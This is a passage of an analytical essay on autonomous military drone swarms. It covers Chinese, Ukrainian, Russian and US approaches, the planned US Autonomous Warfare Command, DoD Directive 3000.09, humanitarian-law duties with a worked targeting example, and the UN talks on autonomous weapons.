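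The PLA starts from a more centralised system than NATO armies do. Commanders share authority with political commissars, party committees take major decisions collectively, and the party insists on absolute control of the armed forces. The PLA's own press has also complained about the "five incapables", meaning officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle the unexpected. Mission command requires similar abilities.

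Autonomous groups could appeal to such an army because they offer quick local reactions without requiring more trust in junior officers. Senior commanders would set the objectives and limits, and the vehicles would work out the details among themselves. This would combine strong central command with decentralised coordination, which Scharre's scale allows at different levels. But this appeal is an inference from the PLA's situation, and the party's wish for control could equally make it reluctant to let software make important decisions. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles and found defence experts worried about poor data, inadequate testing and systems they could not trust.

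In early 2026, Chinese state television claimed that one soldier could supervise more than 200 drones that coordinated with one another. The claim is unverified, and viewers cannot tell from footage of drones flying together whether they negotiated, followed a script or had technicians helping off camera. Even DARPA's well-documented ratio of one operator to 174 vehicles did not count four other human roles.

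### Incentives and central units in Ukraine and Russia

Ukraine has delegated some decisions that other armies make centrally, though to people rather than machines. Its drone crews earn points for hits they can prove on video and spend them on equipment in an online market. The government sets the points for each type of target. It can redirect many crews without giving them orders by raising the points for, say, enemy drone operators. The prices in Bertsekas's auction steer vehicles in a similar way. One weakness of the scheme is that a crew may prefer the target that earns the most points to the one its local commander needs destroyed.

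Russia has relied more on Rubikon, a central organisation that develops drone tactics and sends specialist teams to important sectors. Neither approach depends on machines that make decisions. In late 2026 Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser in Ukraine now at CSIS, said that technology for flying drones with little or no human intervention still fell short of its promise (Defense Daily, *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy*).

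### The planned US Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to manage this shift. The United States has 11 combatant commands, the top-level headquarters that run operations in a region or for a particular function. It last added one in 2019, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

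Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, writes that the new command would support the regional headquarters. An officer in the Pacific would still run operations there, while the new command supplied machines and trained people. The new command would have its own staff, budget, purchasing authority and career paths.

Hegseth's memo set a target date of 1 October 2027 and created Project Agincourt to prepare the command. An office for unmanned systems leads the work under Owen West, the head of the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser. Its founding memo, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, makes it the "single joint integrator" for every unmanned and autonomous programme. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.)

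The plan does not prescribe a control architecture. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* cites a letter of 19 October in which West and Strasiser said that each regional commander should be able to choose a different mix of systems, and that results in competitions, exercises and combat would determine which ones grow. The commander in the Pacific might then buy groups of systems that organise themselves while the commander in Europe relied on central planners, which would at least allow the two approaches to be compared.

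On 14 October the Pentagon said it was folding the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a partner in the orchestrator contest, into a new Task Force Autonomous Warfare within Special Operations Command (UA.News, *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*). The law firm Greenberg Traurig expects the task force to handle operational testing, training and deployment, and West's office to handle development (*Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, 2026). Each service will also set up its own component of the Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Myers and Tucker (*Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The Army has already ordered the creation of a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command.

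According to Greenberg Traurig, the president can create a combatant command under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, although some reports, including The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress*, say the new command cannot exist without approval from Congress. The Senate would still have to confirm its commander, and its special budget and buying powers may need new legislation. Without those powers, the command could direct forces and advise on purchases but would have much less power over what the services buy.

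The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed something similar, a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget line and authority over operational tests. The House's version of the defence bill does not include it. Democrats won both chambers in November, so if Congress fails to pass a final bill by 3 January 2027, both versions expire and the work starts again under Democratic committee leaders, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

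Funding is also uncertain. The Pentagon planned to spend nearly $55 billion on the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, according to UA.News. Myers (2026) reports in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* that the new command's start-up funds are to come from a separate spending bill that may not pass. The administration wants $350 billion from that bill, but the House's budget resolution allows only $60 billion for defence measures. By late November, Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* said the prospects for the full amount were reaching a dead end.

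The planning continues regardless. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the leaders of Project Agincourt issued an internal memo two months after Hegseth's announcement, with near-term deadlines for setting up the command.

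## Rules on human judgement over the use of force

A commander who hands a mission to a group of armed vehicles still makes some of the decisions to use force, and the architecture determines how many. A person can decide at four points:

- setting the class of targets the group may attack, with an area and a time limit;
- approving a particular target;
- approving the pairing of a weapon with that target;
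- aborting the attack.

| | Class and area | Target | Pairing | Abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Before launch | Before launch | Before launch | Only if the weapon has a link and accepts the order |
| Playbook | Before launch | Only for targets already on a list | No; people approve a rule and the software applies it | As above |
| Central planner | Before launch or during the mission | Yes, if the planner waits for approval | Yes, if the planner waits for approval | Yes, while the links work |
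| Vehicle-to-vehicle allocation | Before launch, or later by radio | Yes, if a person supplies or confirms each target | Usually no | Only for vehicles that receive the order |
| Crewed-uncrewed team | During the mission | Yes | Yes, if the crew orders a particular aircraft to fire | Yes, while the link works |

Vehicles that divide targets among themselves by auction take over the pairing decision first, because the purpose of an auction is to make that decision. Designers could require a person to approve every division, but the group would then need a link to that person and have to wait for an answer, which removes much of the reason for negotiating locally. A script leaves the first three decisions with people, but they make all three before launch, when they know least about conditions at the target.

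A strike in Ukraine shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell which targeting decisions people made and which they left to software. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) relays a New York Times investigation of a Russian drone that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July. Operators reportedly directed the drone towards the station, and software then picked the object to hit, probably propane tanks. Investigators inferred this from a computer and visual-recognition software found in the wreckage.

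### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons dates from 2012, when Scharre led the working group that drafted it. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) comments on the January 2023 version, the first major update. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to issue another update. As of December 2026, it is unclear whether he issued one. US law requires him to tell the congressional defence committees about a change, but not the public. The 2023 version is the latest that outsiders can be sure of, and parts of it may be out of date.

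The U.S. Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) counts even an operator-supervised weapon as autonomous, because it can fire without approval. A weapon is semi-autonomous only if an operator selects its targets, individually or as "specific target groups".

A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. An officer who approves an attack on "the six launchers in that wood" has therefore selected targets, while one who approves an attack on "any launcher of that type within 20 km" has not. A weapon that carries out the second order is autonomous, however precisely the order limits area and time. The Zaporizhzhia drone could have been semi-autonomous or autonomous in the American sense, because the wreckage doesn't show what its operators intended. It was semi-autonomous if they chose the petrol station as the target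 and the software only picked an aim point, and autonomous if they sent it to look for something worth hitting.

The directive requires designers of both kinds of weapon to preserve "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. The Congressional Research Service takes the phrase to mean broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. On that reading, an officer might exercise enough judgement by choosing when and where to launch the weapon.

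Other requirements are easier to test. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off the engagement or get more input from the operator. A vehicle that has lost its link to the operator cannot get more input, so it must break off.

Autonomous weapons generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The officials check whether the design allows enough human judgement, what the tests have shown or will cover, how the weapon accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and whether lawyers have reviewed it. A substantial change to the algorithms or the intended targets requires a new review.

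Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode are exempt from this review. A group of missiles with a setting that lets it add its own targets would need the review even if commanders rarely used the setting. The directive also exempts some non-lethal weapons, as well as supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or deployed uncrewed vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a statutory text in AGORA, requires the secretary to give notice of waivers.

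The directive regulates autonomous weapons without banning any. Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) made this point when the current version appeared, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called the policy an inadequate response to the risks. It is hard to judge how strict the review is in practice. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 congressional study that reported no known case of a weapon going through it. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official declined to discuss individual weapons. Perhaps no programme had needed the review, or the reviews were secret.

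For an October 2026 report, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The directive requires monitoring of fielded weapons, but the survey does not show that anyone broke it, because the ten projects included surveillance and decision aids as well as target recognition, and some were at an early stage.

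The Pentagon also appears to be planning more delegation to AI. It revised its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing the change. The revised doctrine describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. These statements can both be accurate, since the doctrine describes future systems and the official was describing current practice.

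US Senator Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Hegseth how he would limit the risks if the new directive shortened testing or curtailed human judgement. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the definitions over replacing them. Anthropic, an AI supplier, sought a contractual assurance that the military would not use its models in fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth insisted on any use the Pentagon considered lawful, and the dispute went to court (Broadband Breakfast, *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By contrast, the June memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can, without government approval, disable or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on.

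### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

A weapon that satisfies the directive must still comply with international humanitarian law, which governs how all sides fight. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) lists three of its duties: to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, and to take feasible precautions to protect them. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, sets out these duties in detail. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

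Suppose an officer approves attacks on three radars by three autonomous vehicles. The plan sends vehicle B, which carries 5 kg of explosive, to radar 1, vehicle A, which carries 40 kg, to radar 2, and vehicle C to radar 3. A family lives 60 m from radar 1. The enemy shoots down B on the way, and the two remaining vehicles reassign A to radar 1.

Distinction concerns what the vehicle attacks. Radar 1 is a military object whichever vehicle hits it, so swapping the vehicles does not affect this part of the officer's assessment. Events on the ground can, for example if the radar's crew surrenders while A is flying there.

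Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The expected harm depends heavily on which weapon is used. The distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of the amount of explosive. A's charge is eight times as large as B's, so its blast produces the same pressure twice as far away. If B's blast is dangerous out to 40 m, A's is dangerous out to 80 m. The house was outside the danger area when the officer approved the list and is inside it after the swap.

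The expected advantage can change too. If the three radars guard the same corridor and another attack has already opened it, destroying radar 1 may achieve little. Harm that was acceptable before launch might then be excessive.

Precautions include verifying the target, choosing weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and cancelling an attack once it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. Verification becomes less reliable as time passes. Suppose cars carrying civilians stop to shelter beside radar 1 at random, on average once every 30 minutes. The chance that at least one car has arrived *t* minutes after the last photograph is 1 − *e*^(−*t*/30), which is 28% after 10 minutes and 74% after 40. A new division of work that delays the attack by half an hour therefore weakens the assessment, even if the weapon stays the same.

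The Protocol places these duties on people, "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The officer who approved the list can cancel the attack only if somebody who can still recall A learns of the civilians.

### Re-dividing a list of approved targets

The directive's wording suggests that the two vehicles did not make a new decision to engage when they sent A to radar 1. A semi-autonomous weapon may prioritise selected targets and choose when to fire, provided the operator keeps control over target selection. Pairing weapons with targets is not among the directive's examples, but the list is open-ended, and the definition of target selection covers identifying a target without mentioning the weapon. A group that only re-divides an approved list of targets among its members is therefore probably semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review.

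Military practice supports this view. When an enemy shoots down one aircraft in a formation, another pilot may take over its target without new approval from headquarters. The officer had a reason for wanting all three radars destroyed. If A has to request permission over a jammed link, radar 1 may survive and guide missiles at the crewed aircraft that follow.

The other side can cite the risk to the house. The officer accepted a 5 kg charge at a certain time, and nobody has judged whether a 40 kg charge half an hour later would be acceptable. The comparison with pilots is also incomplete, because a pilot who takes over a target can notice the house, realise that the bomb is too large and break off, while A may have no sensor that can detect the family and no rule for what to do about them.

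The second argument is stronger where the new pairing changes the expected harm, but the first seems right in an empty desert. It therefore matters whether anyone assessed the new pairing, and staff can do much of that assessment before launch. Three vehicles and three targets have nine possible pairings. Ten of each have 100, which lawyers and weapons specialists could examine one by one, even though there are 3.6 million ways to give every vehicle its own target. The officer can prohibit vehicle A from attacking radar 1, set an expiry time for every other pairing, and have a monitor on each vehicle enforce both limits.

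This protection reduces what the group can achieve. If the scores from the search task stand for the value of attacking the three radars, the group scores 15 after losing B when A may attack radar 1, and 11 when it may not. Checking pairs separately can also miss combined effects. Three attacks might each be acceptable alone but together cut off a village's water and its only road, so the staff would also need to limit the total harm.

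The legal position changes much more if the group may add targets to the list. No operator has selected the new target, so under the directive the weapon becomes autonomous and needs senior review unless an exemption applies. Distinction also depends on the vehicles' sensors, whereas people had checked the intelligence on the listed radars beforehand. The group avoids this if it sends its finding to a person who adds the target, or if an operator supplies the new target, as one could have done through the ground station on Golden Horde's last flight.

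Some additions to a target group are harder to classify. Suppose an officer approves a battery of six launchers as a target, and the autonomous systems find a seventh beside them. The seventh arguably belongs to the target if the officer selected the battery as a unit, but it does not if the officer selected six particular vehicles. The directive gives examples of target groups but no rule for when their membership changes, so the order should specify whether the target is the unit or the individual vehicles.

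### Meaningful human control over a group

Campaigners want a stricter test than "appropriate" judgement. In 2013 the British organisation Article 36 called for meaningful human control over individual attacks. For a group of thirty drones, the number of decisions a person must control depends on what counts as one attack. One approval covers the whole sortie if it is a single attack, but thirty decisions are needed if each drone's strike counts separately.

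The law partly supports both readings. Britain, Germany and several other states have declared that they judge the military advantage of an attack as a whole, not of isolated parts of it. But Additional Protocol I forbids a bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town as one. Assigning scattered urban targets to one swarm therefore does not make them a single objective.

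In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a philosophical test with two conditions, neither of which requires counting attacks. The system's behaviour must respond to the reasons that matter to the people responsible for it, and the outcome must be traceable to at least one person who understood what the system could do and accepted responsibility. An auction in which A bids only on distance and fuel fails the first condition, because the family beside radar 1 makes no difference to its bid. Subtracting expected civilian harm from the bid would help if the data were good. The officer meets the second condition only if he or she knows before launch that the vehicles can swap.

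Writers on swarms disagree less about whether humans should keep control than about where they can exercise it. Verbruggen (2019) focuses on the problem that one person cannot direct every member of a large swarm, which leaves some decisions to the swarm. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, writing for the UN's disarmament research institute in 2020, put more weight on the decisions people make before launch. But Article 36's wording suggests that such decisions control an attack only as far as people could foresee that particular attack. Advocates of meaningful human command, by contrast, think others in the debate ask for too much direct control.

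Decisions made before launch can control a great deal when weapons fly for ten minutes towards a fixed list of targets, but much less when drones circle for six hours and repeatedly re-divide targets among themselves. On the longer flights, the pairing and abort decisions matter most.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding law that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Since 2021 it has described unpredictable weapons as those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A group of vehicles that swap targets could still count as predictable if every permitted pairing of vehicle and target had acceptable effects, even though nobody knew which vehicle would hit which radar. A group running a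 learned policy that nobody could predict under jamming would probably be prohibited. The ICRC's proposed restrictions on other weapons include limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use. A playbook or an onboard monitor could enforce most of these.

### The UN negotiations

States have discussed rules on human judgement over the use of force for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. A group of government experts has been drafting possible text. Its drafts call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combining "judgment", the term the United States prefers, with "control", which many other states want. "Context-appropriate" allows the amount of human judgement and control to vary, so a ship under missile attack could leave more to its automated defences than a force attacking a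 town could leave to its weapons. The phrase also leaves much room for disagreement about how much is required for a swarm that re-divides itself.

In September 2026, the experts agreed on the elements of a possible instrument but left open whether it would be legally binding. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a resolution that the ICRC describes as a call to negotiate an instrument. The treaty's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, and seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed formal negotiations on binding rules.

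Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. The convention works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) adds that several formal meetings were cancelled because of Russian objections over procedure, and that the talks ran past 4 a.m. on the last night.

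The conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. It did not ban any weapon or open treaty negotiations. The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a "significant achievement", but the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

The outcome goes further than that of the previous review conference, in December 2021. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reports that that conference only returned the subject to the experts. At the time, the United States preferred a non-binding text, which it said would clarify what existing law requires, and Russia did not want to commit itself in advance. The American argument has some merit, because the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution already apply to every attack. But those duties do not specify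 when a person must check again after a swarm changes its plan, and a non-binding text would let each state decide that for itself.

Supporters of a ban could negotiate outside the convention, where a few states cannot block them, as states did for anti-personnel mines. Such a treaty would not bind military powers that stayed out of it, though the mine ban has influenced some powers that did not join.

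Even a binding treaty might not stop a swarm from reassigning targets among its vehicles. The ICRC defines autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, select and apply force to targets without further human intervention. If a person selected all the targets before launch, such as three radars, a swarm that only changes which vehicle attacks which radar may fall outside this definition and any ban that relies on it.
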